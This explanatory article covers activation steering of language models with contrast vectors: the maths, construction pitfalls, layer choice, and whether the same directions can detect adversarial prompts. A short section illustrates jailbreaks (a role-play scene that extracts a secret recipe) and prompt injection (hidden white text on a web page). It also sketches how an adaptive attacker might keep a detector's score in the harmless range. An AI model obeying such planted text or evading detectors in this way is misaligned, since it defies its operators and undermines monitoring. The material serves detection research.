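# Steering language models with contrast vectors, and using the same directions to detect adversarial prompts

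## Activations, contrast vectors and adversarial prompts

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its weights or the prompt. The usual tool is a contrast vector. To make one, researchers run the model on examples that have some property, such as cheerful sentences, and on matched examples that lack it. They then subtract the second group's average activations from the first group's. Adding this vector to the activations while the model generates text tends to push the text towards the property, and subtracting it tends to push the text away.

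The same vector can also be used to measure how far a model's activations already lie along its direction. This measurement might help detect adversarial prompts, which are inputs built to make a model do what its developer or operator trained or told it not to do. A vector that steers well may not detect well, because the two uses have different requirements.

### How a prompt becomes the next word

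A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word given the words so far. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the string "So long and thanks for", where an example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. To write text, the program picks a word according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer string.

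Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most English tokens are roughly words, often with a space attached. Words in other languages are split into smaller pieces. For example, Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of one of Einstein's papers. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, and for each number the model stores a list of values, called the token's embedding.

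That list then passes through a stack of layers. In the 2025 draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin give 12 layers for a small version of GPT-3 and 96 for the large one. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward part, which works on each token separately. Neither part replaces the list it receives. Each computes an update and adds it on. The running total for a token is its residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define as the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far:

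h = e + u₁ + u₂ + … + uₖ

Here e is the embedding, uᵢ is what layer i adds, and h is the activation after layer k. An activation is the list of numbers a model holds for one token at one layer, treated as a vector. This vector has 768 entries in the smallest GPT-2 model and can have tens of thousands in large models.

This additive design makes steering easy to implement. A researcher adds a vector v, scaled by a steering strength α, at layer k. This changes h to h + αv, and the later layers process the sum exactly as if an earlier layer had produced the extra term. Elhage and colleagues point out that information added to the stream persists unless a later layer removes it. The final effect still isn't a simple sum, because the later layers compute their own updates from the altered stream.

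The model multiplies the last token's final activation by a matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into next-token probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so that the results are positive and sum to one. Jurafsky and Martin add that the residual stream represents the current token in the early layers and usually represents the next token in the later layers. The same vector can therefore have quite different effects at different layers.

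### The arithmetic, with two numbers instead of thousands

Suppose activations had only two entries. Two thankful sentences give (3, 6) and (5, 4), and two complaints give (0, 2) and (2, 0). The thankful average is (4, 5), the complaining average is (1, 1), and the contrast vector is the difference:

(4, 5) − (1, 1) = (3, 4)

Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8), which has length one and keeps only the direction.

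Steering adds the contrast vector, multiplied by a steering strength, to an activation. Starting from the activation (1, 1), a strength of 1 gives (4, 5), the average activation for the thankful sentences. A strength of 2 gives (7, 9), well beyond the activation for either thankful sentence, and a strength of −1 gives (−2, −3).

A dot product multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results. The dot product of an activation with a unit-length direction is called its projection score. A new sentence with activation (2, 6) scores 2 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.8 = 6.0. This is closer to the thankful average's score of 6.4 than to the complaining average's 1.4, so the new sentence looks thankful. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, which puts it on a scale from −1 to 1. The new sentence has a cosine similarity of 0.95. If its activation doubled to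 (4, 12), the projection score would double too, but the cosine similarity would not change.

The activation (−2, 9) also has a projection score of 6.0, although it lies some way from (2, 6), because the score measures only position along one line. The score therefore discards one dimension of an activation with two entries, and 767 dimensions of an activation with 768.

Subtraction is needed because any English sentence produces large activations that reflect grammar, position and much else, so an average over thankful sentences alone would include all of these. Subtracting the average for a matched group of sentences cancels most of what the two groups share. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* explains concept directions with a simpler case, an imaginary AI of three neurons that sits at zero until the researcher brings up cats. Its average activation on cats gives the "cat direction"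 without any subtraction. In a real model, any other difference that happens to accompany the property remains after subtraction, so careful matching is important.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that works on a model's activations. A projection score with a cut-off is about the simplest kind. Most probes get their weights from training on labelled examples, but computing a contrast vector requires only two averages.

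### From word analogies to steering vectors

Vector arithmetic on words predates today's chatbots. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) trained models that gave each word a single fixed vector, then tested whether differences between vectors stood for relations. For example, subtracting the vector for "big" from the vector for "biggest" and adding the vector for "small" should give a vector close to that of "smallest". Their skip-gram model correctly answered 55% of 8,869 questions about meaning (capitals, currencies, family terms) and 59% of 10,675 questions about grammar. The scoring was strict because only an exact match counted, but the search excluded the words in the question. Without that exclusion, the nearest word in the example could have been "small", so the results are weaker evidence of clean arithmetic than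 the famous examples suggest.

In *Sampling Generative Networks*, White (2016) later used one vector from an image generator both to change faces and to classify them. The networks White worked with turn a photograph of a face into a vector and turn vectors back into faces. Following earlier work by Larsen and colleagues, White subtracted the average vector for unsmiling faces from the average for smiling ones. Adding the difference to the vectors of other faces made those faces smile. White also classified new faces as smiling or not by taking the dot product of each face's vector with the smile vector.

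Removing a smile with the first smile vectors also made the face more masculine. Smiling women made up 31% of the photographs and smiling men only 17%, so the difference of averages reflected gender as well as smiling. White fixed this by duplicating images until the groups were balanced.

White's results also show, though the paper does not remark on it, that a vector can edit faces convincingly and still be a poor smile detector. The smile vector from a variational autoencoder classified faces with 87% accuracy. The one from a generative adversarial network managed 68%, when always guessing "not smiling" would have scored about 52%, yet White shows faces from that network visibly changing as they move along the vector. The weakness may lie in how the network encodes photographs rather than in the vector, since accuracy also fell by more than ten points for open mouths and high cheekbones,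 while the average over all forty attributes fell by only two.

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, applied the idea to a language model, the smallest GPT-2. They first found vectors by optimisation rather than subtraction. For each target sentence, they added a random vector to the model's activations and adjusted it by gradient descent to make the model produce that sentence. Vectors added at the first token only, after the attention part of layer 6 in the middle of the network, scored 99.8 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with the target. Vectors added at the embeddings scored 34, even when added at every token, and those added just before the final output step scored about 7.

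They then applied White's arithmetic to these vectors. They averaged the vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative sentences from Yelp reviews, subtracted one average from the other, and added the difference, at various strengths, to the vectors for new sentences. "The desserts were very bland" was unchanged at strength 1.0, but at 1.5 "very bland" became "very tasty". In the other direction, "the taste is excellent!" became repetitive text about bitter taste at 1.5, and became "the taste is unpleasant" only at 2.0. The method could shift sentiment, but it needed a separate optimisation for every sentence.

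*Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) removed the need to optimise the steering vector. Its method, Activation Addition, runs the model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracts one prompt's activations from the other's. Contrastive Activation Addition, which appeared later the same year, averages such differences over many pairs. By then, finding a steering vector took little more computation than running the model on a few examples, and anyone who had one could also use it to compute projection scores.

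### Adversarial prompts

An adversarial prompt can make a language model drop its instructions without using a disguise or a story. For example, a bakery might tell the chat assistant on its website to discuss only baked goods and to keep the ginger cake recipe secret. A visitor might then find by trial and error that adding a string of odd punctuation after a question makes the assistant ignore those instructions and talk about football.

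A jailbreak is an adversarial prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. For example, the assistant declines when a user asks outright for the ginger cake recipe, but gives the recipe, including quantities, when the user asks for a scene in which an old baker reads it aloud to an apprentice.

Prompt injection hides the adversarial instruction in material the model processes, such as a web page or document. For example, an employee might ask the assistant to summarise a flour supplier's page that contains, in white text on a white background, an instruction to end every answer with the word "pineapple". If the summary ends with "pineapple", the injection has worked. The employee's request and the word are both harmless, but this is an attack because the instruction came from the page. A direction that tracks harmful content could therefore be useful against many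 jailbreaks but provide little signal for detecting this injection.

### How to score a detector

A detector gives each input a score and flags those above a threshold. Recall is the share of attacks it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never reduces either, so neither is very informative without the other. When attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than detected attacks. For example, if 10 of 10,000 prompts are attacks, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate catches nine attacks and raises about 100 false alarms.

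AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the detector scores a random attack above a random harmless input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If two attacks score 6 and 4, and three harmless prompts score 5, 1 and 0, the attack scores higher in five of the six pairings, for an AUROC of 0.83. A detector with a high AUROC can still be unusable if the few harmless inputs that score above attacks are ones that users send often.

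All these figures hold for the data they were measured on, but they may not hold under distribution shift, when a method is used on data that differs from the data it was built on. For example, a detector developed on short English role-play jailbreaks may have to process long documents, other languages, or tricks invented after its developers collected their examples.

### Does reading the direction reveal the attack?

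If a direction changes a model's behaviour when added, does reading the same direction reveal an attack? A successful steering experiment doesn't settle this. It starts from an activation the researcher chose to change and shows what follows. A detector has to work backwards from an activation that somebody else's prompt produced. For steering to carry over into dependable detection, five things must hold:

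1. The direction separates the examples. Activations with the property must score differently along it from activations without, and White's second smile vector shows that this can be weak even where the edits look good.

2. The model uses the direction. The direction might merely accompany the property, as masculine features accompanied unsmiling faces. Steering is the natural test, since changing something the model uses should change what it does. A detector could in principle run on a mere accompaniment, but then nothing would oblige an attack to disturb it.

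3. Attacks leave a trace on it. An attack may reach its goal by some other route through the model. Or it may move the activation the wrong way for the detector: if a jailbreak works by pushing down the refusal direction, which makes a model refuse when added, its activation will look more like that of a harmless request.

4. The trace appears on new prompts, including kinds of attack and kinds of ordinary text that played no part in computing the vector or setting the threshold.

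5. The trace survives an adaptive attacker, meaning one who knows the detector and designs inputs to avoid it. Such an attacker looks for a prompt that still produces the forbidden behaviour while its projection score stays in the harmless range. Since very different activations can share a score, there is a lot of room to search. How much of that room is any use to the attacker depends on the second condition: if the model cannot produce the behaviour without moving along the direction, lowering the score spoils the attack.

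## Computing a contrast vector from paired prompts

White's first smile vectors also encoded gender, because the two groups of photographs differed in gender as well as in smiling. The quality of a language model's contrast vector also depends mostly on the examples and on where in the model the researcher reads the activations.

### The procedure

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, works through the steps with a simple behaviour:

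1. Name the property. Here it is myopia, a preference for a small reward now over a larger one later.
2. Write pairs of texts that differ only in the property. One question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, and lists the options as (A) 100 dollars after a week and (B) 10 dollars right now. The positive text is this question followed by "Answer: (B", and the negative text is the same question followed by "Answer: (A".
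3. Run the model on each text separately.
4. Record the activation at one layer and one token. Braun reads the answer letter at layer 13 of the 32 layers in Llama 2 7B Chat, which gives 4,096 numbers per text.
5. Subtract the negative activation from the positive one.
6. Repeat with other questions and average the differences. Braun uses 250 pairs.

As a formula:

v = (1/N) Σ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

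N is the number of pairs, xᵢ is a question, yᵢ⁺ and yᵢ⁻ are the answers with and without the property, and a(…) is the activation at the chosen layer and token. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues introduced this method, called Contrastive Activation Addition, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). Making a vector took them less than five minutes on a single GPU.

The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so shuffling the negative texts among the pairs would not change v. Pairing is still useful because it ensures that both groups contain the same questions and lets the researcher inspect the differences one by one.

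Some behaviours have no natural negative partner. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a common fallback, which is to subtract the average activation over the whole dataset, positive examples included, from the average over the positive examples. If a share p of the dataset shows the behaviour, the result is (1 − p) times the difference between the averages of the positive examples and the rest, so the vector is shorter but has the same direction. However, the rest of the dataset may differ from the positive examples in many other ways, and those differences need not cancel.

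### What cancels and what stays

Suppose an activation has two entries, one that rises with the property and one that rises with the length of the text. Three positive examples give (3, 1), (5, 2) and (4, 3). Their negative partners give (1, 1), (1, 3) and (1, 2). The averages are (4, 2) and (1, 2), so the contrast vector is:

(4, 2) − (1, 2) = (3, 0)

The texts vary in length, but the average length is the same in both groups, so the second entry cancels. The three pair differences, (2, 0), (4, −1) and (3, 1), also average to (3, 0).

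Now suppose the positive texts are longer, which raises each of their second entries by 2. Their average becomes (4, 4) and the contrast vector becomes (3, 2). Adding this vector would push the model towards longer text as well as towards the property. The vector would also make a poor detector. Along the clean direction, a typical short positive text at (4, 2) scores 4 and a very long negative text at (1, 7) scores 1. Along the contaminated direction they score 4.4 and 4.7, so the negative text ranks above the positive one. Jailbreaks can raise the same problem, because a request wrapped in a story is longer than the plain request. A vector computed from the two groups without controlling for length may partly detect long prompts.

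If the researcher knows the direction of the unwanted difference, they can remove that difference from v by replacing v with v − (v · u)u, where u is the unit vector in that direction. Here u is (0, 1), and the formula turns (3, 2) back into (3, 0).

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested this by deliberately introducing a confound. For each of ten concepts, they built one set of examples with a natural mix of topics and another of the same size in which about 90% came from a single topic. They computed each concept's vector by subtracting the average over all concepts from that concept's average. The vectors' steering score, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 0.565 with the natural mix and 0.306 with the skewed examples. The cosine similarity between the skewed vectors and the topic direction reached 0.849, and removing the topic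 direction raised the score to 0.583.

That fix requires topic labels. Xenos and colleagues also propose a method that doesn't need them. It keeps only the directions along which activations vary more for the target concept than for other concepts. It scored 0.543 on the skewed examples. However, the method needs data on several other concepts and can only suppress unwanted variation that also appears in that data.

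### One pair or hundreds

Using a single pair of prompts, as Activation Addition does, is a quick way to test an idea. But the vector then contains every difference between "Love" and "Hate" at full strength, including differences in spelling and in the words' other uses.

Averaging over N pairs shrinks random differences roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so 100 pairs leave about a tenth of the noise of one pair. Panickssery and colleagues used hundreds of pairs for this reason, noting that the single-pair method did not work consistently across behaviours or prompts. Fewer pairs may be enough, since *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses about 50 per behaviour, and Hao and colleagues found diminishing returns at about 80 samples.

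Adding more pairs does not remove a difference that recurs in every pair. In the worked example, the length gap would still add 2 to the second entry after a million pairs. The choice of questions also affects the vector's direction. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026), vectors from two pools of 80 question pairs pointed in different directions, although both came from subtracting wrong answers from correct ones. Pairs with larger differences also have more influence on a plain average, but in that experiment rescaling every difference to the same magnitude hardly changed the direction.

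### What the pairs should look like

Multiple-choice pairs are the easiest to match, since the two texts are identical up to the last letter. To check whether a letter could represent a behaviour such as sycophancy, Panickssery and colleagues forced the model to give a particular letter and let it continue. It typically went on to justify that answer. The drawbacks are that the two texts differ in the letter as well as the behaviour, and that picking an option from a list differs from showing the behaviour in conversation.

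Full answers are closer to ordinary use, but two answers usually differ in many ways besides the property. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used full answers to build a benchmark of 500 concepts. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples, which were answers that worked in a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The model to be steered wrote the negative examples by answering separately chosen instructions. A contrast vector from these data can therefore pick up the difference between the two models' writing styles as well as the concept.

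A third option is to add an instruction to the positive prompts. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) asked for the model's thoughts on 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make of it". Half of the prompts began with an extra sentence, for example one telling the model to personify someone who is afraid of marriage. This scales well because a new concept needs only a new sentence, and they covered 512 concepts. But the extra sentence also makes every positive prompt longer and tells the model to play a role, so the vector may include role-play in general.

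Paired prompts are harder to write for a single word than for a behavior like refusal. A model can either refuse a request or comply with it, but a word like "bank" has no equally natural pair of responses. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) instead uses lists of clues, as in a guessing game. To separate "bank" from "treasury", it includes "money" and "finance" in both lists, then adds "teller" and "account" to the list for "bank" and "bonds" and "reserve" to the list for "treasury". The shared clues keep both prompts in the same subject area.

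Clue lists also worked for behaviour. On harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, the clue-list vector raised a judge's refusal score from 0.46 to 1.66 out of 2, compared with 1.36 for the vector from multiple-choice pairs. On harmless requests, where a lower score is better, the clue-list vector scored 0.28 and the multiple-choice vector 0.58. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format, because the clue-list vector averaged three contrasts and Wang and colleagues had filtered the pairs.

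### Which token to read

The main argument for reading the activation at the last token is that attention only brings in information from earlier tokens, so no other token's activation can reflect the whole prompt. In multiple-choice pairs, the two prompts differ only in the answer letter at the end, so every earlier token has the same activation in both. Averaging over all the tokens in a 100-token prompt would therefore give a vector in the same direction but a hundredth as long.

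Averaging over tokens makes more sense for properties spread throughout a text. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) reports better results from averaging when the property is the text's language, and attributes this to the last token's sensitivity to position and punctuation. However, averaging dilutes a property that shows up at only a few tokens.

"The last token" is also less definite than it sounds. Chat models wrap each message in a template, so every prompt ends with the same few tokens, which announce the assistant's turn. Davarmanesh and colleagues compared four of these in Llama 3.1 8B, counting the share of concepts they could steer successfully:

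| Token read | Fears | Moods | Average over five kinds of concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens the turn's header | 74.5% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| The word "assistant" | 9.3% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
| Marker that closes the header | 10.3% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Line break | 12.1% | 96.9% | 39.9% |
| Chosen separately at each layer | 72.7% | 99.0% | 78.2% |

The last row comes from a rule that picks the token with the highest attention to the added instruction at each layer. The figures are for vectors from a trained method, but Davarmanesh and colleagues saw a similar pattern with mean differences. A researcher who read activations only at the marker that closes the header might conclude that the model has no usable direction for most fears, when they would have found one two tokens earlier.

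Simple indexing errors can cause similar problems. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that reading activations at a fixed position often captured padding or the end-of-sequence token instead of the answer. Locating the closing parenthesis after the answer letter in each model's tokens fixed this. Printing the token at the chosen position for a few examples would catch such errors.

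### Averages, principal components and trained vectors

The mean difference has a simple justification. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that it is the vector v that minimises the expected squared error

E‖h⁺ − h⁻ − v‖²

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations of a pair. The derivative with respect to v is −2E[h⁺ − h⁻ − v], which is zero only when v equals the average difference. So no other fixed vector brings the negative activations closer, on this measure, to their positive partners. The theorem is about activations, however, and does not guarantee the best change in the model's text.

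A common alternative is the first principal component, the direction along which a set of points varies most. It can be useful for exploring data without labels, but it need not be the direction that separates the groups. In the worked example, the pair differences are (2, 0), (4, −1) and (3, 1). Standard principal component analysis (PCA) first subtracts their average, (3, 0), which is exactly the contrast the researcher wants. The remainders, (−1, 0), (1, −1) and (0, 1), vary most along (0.71, −0.71), a direction that gives length as much weight as the property.

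Skipping the subtraction gives (1.00, −0.04), almost the mean difference. One of the two PCA variants in *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, achieves the same thing by subtracting each pair's midpoint from its two activations. Such details may explain why reports conflict on how closely the two methods agree. Panickssery and colleagues cite work in which they gave similar vectors, but Im and Li found positive and negative activations separating in a direction nearly perpendicular to the principal component. A principal component also has no fixed sign, so the researcher has to flip it if the positive examples score lower than the negative ones.

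Im and Li compared the methods on multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering with the mean difference gave the target answer the highest probability for all seven. For refusal it reached 87.5%, compared with 79.2% for the weights of a trained classifier and 64.5% for the first principal component of the differences. In free text, the classifier's weights did better on three of the seven behaviours. That test used the same steering strength for every vector, so the results partly reflect the vectors' lengths.

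*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin et al., 2024) points out an advantage of using the mean difference instead of a principal component. The length of the mean difference is the average gap between the groups, so adding it with a strength of 1 shifts an activation by that gap. Principal components usually have length one, so their strength needs separate tuning.

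A researcher can also train a vector by gradient descent, as Subramani and colleagues did for single sentences, but with all the positive answers as the target. This works on the output directly, at the cost of a training run. *AxBench* covers most of these options and scores each as both a detector and a steering vector. The figures below are averages over two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models:

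| Way of finding the vector | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Weights of a trained probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Trained to make positive answers likelier | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Trained for detection and steering together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| First principal component of differences between random examples | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| First principal component of positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |

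The probe matches the mean difference at detection but steers less than half as well. A probe can separate the two groups using entries that have little effect on what the model writes. The vector trained on the output alone was the worst at steering, so gradient descent doesn't always improve on the mean difference. The vector trained for both tasks had more than twice the steering score of the mean difference and detected about as well.

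For detection alone, these results favour the mean difference, which needs no training. But the detection task may be fairly easy, since a classifier that used only word counts, not activations, reached an AUROC of 0.914. Wu and colleagues note that this classifier exploits statistical regularities in machine-written text.

### How a bad contrast shows

Answer letters are a good place to check for unwanted differences between paired prompts, because the researcher knows exactly what the difference is. When "B" is the positive answer, the pair's difference contains the behaviour plus the gap between "B" and "A", and when "A" is positive, the gap has the opposite sign. If "B" is the positive answer in 70 of 100 pairs, 40% of the gap remains after averaging. An even split cancels the gap, which is why Tan and colleagues randomised the letters.

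To check whether a dataset captures more than the answer letter, Panickssery and colleagues used PCA to plot the activations at that letter in two dimensions. The points could always be separated by letter, and in a useful dataset they also separate by behaviour. For refusal in Llama 2 7B Chat, the separation by behaviour was missing at layer 9 and clear at layer 10. Across behaviours, it appeared about a third of the way through the layers. If the points at the chosen layer group only by letter, an unbalanced average will mostly give a letter vector, and a balanced one may give little but noise. The check isn't conclusive, since a two-dimensional plot can miss a separation that exists in other dimensions.

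Tan and colleagues tested 40 datasets and found that, even with the letters balanced, the same vector often shifted answers more when the positive option had a particular letter. The favoured letter was "B" for a dataset on accepting changes to the model's goals and "A" for one on self-awareness. For some datasets, this bias and a similar one between "Yes" and "No" explained much of the variation in how far the vector shifted answers from one question to the next.

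Imbalanced labels can cause the same problem less visibly. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. A researcher might try to build a vector that improves reasoning by subtracting the model's average activations on examples it gets wrong from those on examples it gets right. If most of the wrong answers are on examples from one class, the result is close to the average for "entailment" minus the average for "contradiction", and adding it pushes the model towards one label regardless of the sentences. Using a principal component instead had the same effect. Balancing the classes within both groups, or swapping the labels in some examples, addresses the cause.

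Another check is to measure the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the final vector. Braun found that steering was more reliable when this similarity was high, so a low value is a useful warning. A high value doesn't rule out contamination, however. In the worked example, the average similarity is 0.97 for the clean vector and stays at 0.97 when length contaminates the vector, because the length gap is present in every pair. Scoring neutral texts that differ only in length would expose the problem.

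Wang and colleagues list length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and the framing of the task as differences that can slip into a vector, and they built a pipeline to catch them. GPT-4o first wrote 500 pairs of clue lists for each pair of words. Some lists gave the answer away, for instance by using "teaching" as a clue for "teacher". Others drifted into another subject, or had single nouns on one side and prose definitions on the other. Four filters cut the 500 pairs to about 130:

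- A word-level filter removed leaked answers, near-synonyms, vague clues such as "thing", and pairs whose lists differed in length by more than two tokens.
- GPT-4o then checked that the two lists matched in subject, difficulty and style.
- A probe on the model's activations had to tell positive lists from negative ones with an AUROC of at least 0.70.
- The last filter removed near-duplicates.

Wang and colleagues measured each filter's contribution by leaving it out. On sentences that already suited the target word, the full pipeline scored 1.28 out of 2. The score fell to 0.84 without the probe filter, 1.11 without the GPT-4o check, 1.18 without the word-level filter, and 1.26 without the removal of duplicates. The probe filter helped most, but it tests only whether the model's activations separate the lists, not why, so a difference in format would help a bad pair pass. Only the word-level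 filter and the GPT-4o check guard against such confounds, and they can catch only differences that someone thought to specify.

Successful steering also doesn't prove that the contrast was clean. Braun made vectors for the same behaviours from seven prompt formats and found that the vectors pointed in different directions but steered about equally well. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a mean difference and a principal component for sentiment had a cosine similarity of −0.54 but statistically equivalent effects on the output. Equivalent effects could also mean that neither vector did much. Either way, a steering test would not have distinguished the two vectors, but they could rank the same prompts in very different orders if used as detectors.

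## Adding and subtracting the vector during generation

A few lines of code can apply a contrast vector by editing the activation at the chosen layer for each new token. Turning the edit off restores the original model.

### Three ways to edit an activation

In these formulas, h is the activation, v is the contrast vector, α is a positive steering strength, and v̂ is v divided by its length:

- Adding the vector: h′ = h + αv
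- Subtracting the vector: h′ = h − αv
- Removing the direction: h′ = h − (h · v̂)v̂

Adding or subtracting the vector shifts every activation by the same amount. Removing its direction subtracts each activation's projection onto that direction, so the new projection score is always zero.

Let v be (3, 0), the clean contrast vector from the earlier worked example, and let the strength be 1. Then v̂ is (1, 0), and an activation's projection score is its first entry.

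| Activation | Vector added | Vector subtracted | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | (7, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (4, 1) | (−2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (−2, 1) | (1, 1) | (−5, 1) | (0, 1) |

Subtraction preserves the differences between the three activations' scores, so later layers still have information about which text had more of the property. Removal erases those differences by setting all three scores to 0. This raises the last activation's score from −2, whereas subtraction never raises a score.

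Removal doesn't require choosing a strength, but it sets the component along the direction to zero, which isn't necessarily a neutral value. In the earlier example, texts without the property averaged 1 on the first entry. Subtraction lowers the first entry of (4, 1) to that average, while removal takes it lower. Vu and Nguyen (2025) add in *Angular Steering* that removal can't partially suppress a property. A later layer can also write the direction back into the residual stream, so removing it at one layer may not be enough.

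The researcher must also choose whether to edit all tokens, only those the model generates, or just a few in the prompt. Editing only the start of the prompt can still affect the whole reply, because attention carries information from the edited tokens to later ones.

### How a shift at one layer changes the output

Part of an added vector may remain in the residual stream until the last layer, where it directly raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others. The vector also affects the scores indirectly by changing what later layers add to the stream.

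Most models rescale activations to a roughly fixed size before each attention or feedforward sublayer, so a vector's effect depends on its length relative to the activation's. A vector of length 5 can transform an activation of length 5 but hardly changes one of length 100. Activations tend to get longer from layer to layer, so the same vector at the same strength changes them less near the end of the network.

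Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced how a refusal vector takes effect in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Attention selects earlier tokens and copies information from them, and the vector could alter either step. The researchers ran each model without steering and saved its attention patterns, which determine the choice of tokens. Forcing the steered run to use these patterns made steering only 9% less effective on average. Fixing the copied information at its unsteered values made steering 64% less effective, and blocking the vector's direct effect on the feedforward layers made it 45% less effective. The vector mainly changed the information that passed through the network, not which tokens the model drew on.

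About a tenth of the connections from the steering layer onwards were enough to recover 85% of the effect. In two of the models, Cheng and colleagues also trained refusal vectors by gradient descent. These had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42 with the mean-difference vector and with each other, but worked through nearly the same connections. This may help explain why Braun's vectors from different prompt formats steered about equally well. But Cheng and colleagues tested only refusal, at one layer per model.

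### Why middle layers usually work best

The usual explanation for why steering works best in the middle layers is that early layers have not yet computed abstract properties, while a change made in a late layer has too few layers after it to act on it. Turner and colleagues found evidence for the first part in GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model. They subtracted the embeddings of "Calm" from those of "Anger" and added the result at layer 20, which had little or no effect on how angry the text was. When they instead added the difference in activations recorded just before layer 2, the model produced a mixture of insults and compliments, and the difference recorded at layer 20 worked better. The layers between the embeddings and layer 20 must have computed much of what made the vector effective.

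Panickssery and colleagues took vectors from layer 13 of the 32 layers in Llama 2 7B Chat and added them at other layers. The vectors still worked, and were even more effective at some earlier layers, but their effect dropped steeply at around layer 17. By then the model may already have used the relevant information. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used a middle layer so that half the network could still process the added vector.

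Adding a shift very early causes a different problem, because later layers can transform it or cancel it out. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) followed trained vectors through a model and found that the resulting shifts soon became almost perpendicular to the vectors trained for later layers. In *Stories in Space* (2026), a shift added at one layer faded within a few layers, while the effect of adding shifts at a range of layers lasted to the output. However, that experiment used a probe's weights as the vector, and probe weights also steered poorly on *AxBench*. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) similarly suggests that earlier interventions leave more computation to correct them.

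The middle layers are only a rough guide to where steering works best. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) tested three models that process images and text. Steering had strong effects from a quarter to half of the way through one model, and weaker effects near the output in all three. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) puts the best range at half to three-quarters of the way through. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), some concepts responded to steering only near the end, at layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) points out that testing every concept at one fixed layer can make steering look unreliable when a different layer would have worked.

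The best layer for steering may also differ from the best layer for detection. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, steering one model at the layer where a probe detected the concept best was no more effective than adding a random direction. Steering at several middle-to-late layers was about 26 times stronger, although some of that gain came from editing more layers.

### Activation Addition

Activation Addition, the single-pair method that Turner and colleagues introduced in 2023, has five steps:

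1. Choose two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pad the shorter one until they have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record every token's activation just before the chosen layer.
3. Subtract one set of activations from the other, token by token. This gives a separate vector for each position.
4. Multiply these vectors by the steering strength.
5. Run the user's prompt up to the same layer, add the vectors to its first few tokens, and let the model continue.

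Without steering, GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". Adding the "Love" minus "Hate" vector changed the continuation to "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Turner and colleagues picked the most striking of three completions for each example, so typical results were weaker.

The method also failed in some cases. Adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" left the text hostile, and a wedding vector at strength 100 produced broken sentences. Another vector came from a prompt stating that a special phrase follows every use of the word "goose". Adding it to a passage about geese produced gibberish. The method could introduce a topic or mood, but it didn't make the model follow a conditional instruction.

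In the best-known result, Turner and colleagues added a wedding vector at layer 6 of GPT-2-XL, and over 90% of completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it. This is a low bar, since a single word counts. Layer 6 is also only an eighth of the way through the network, so the result is an exception to the rule about middle layers. For a range of other topics, steering increased the relevance of completions, as judged by GPT-3.5, by only 5–20%, with no such gain for "art".

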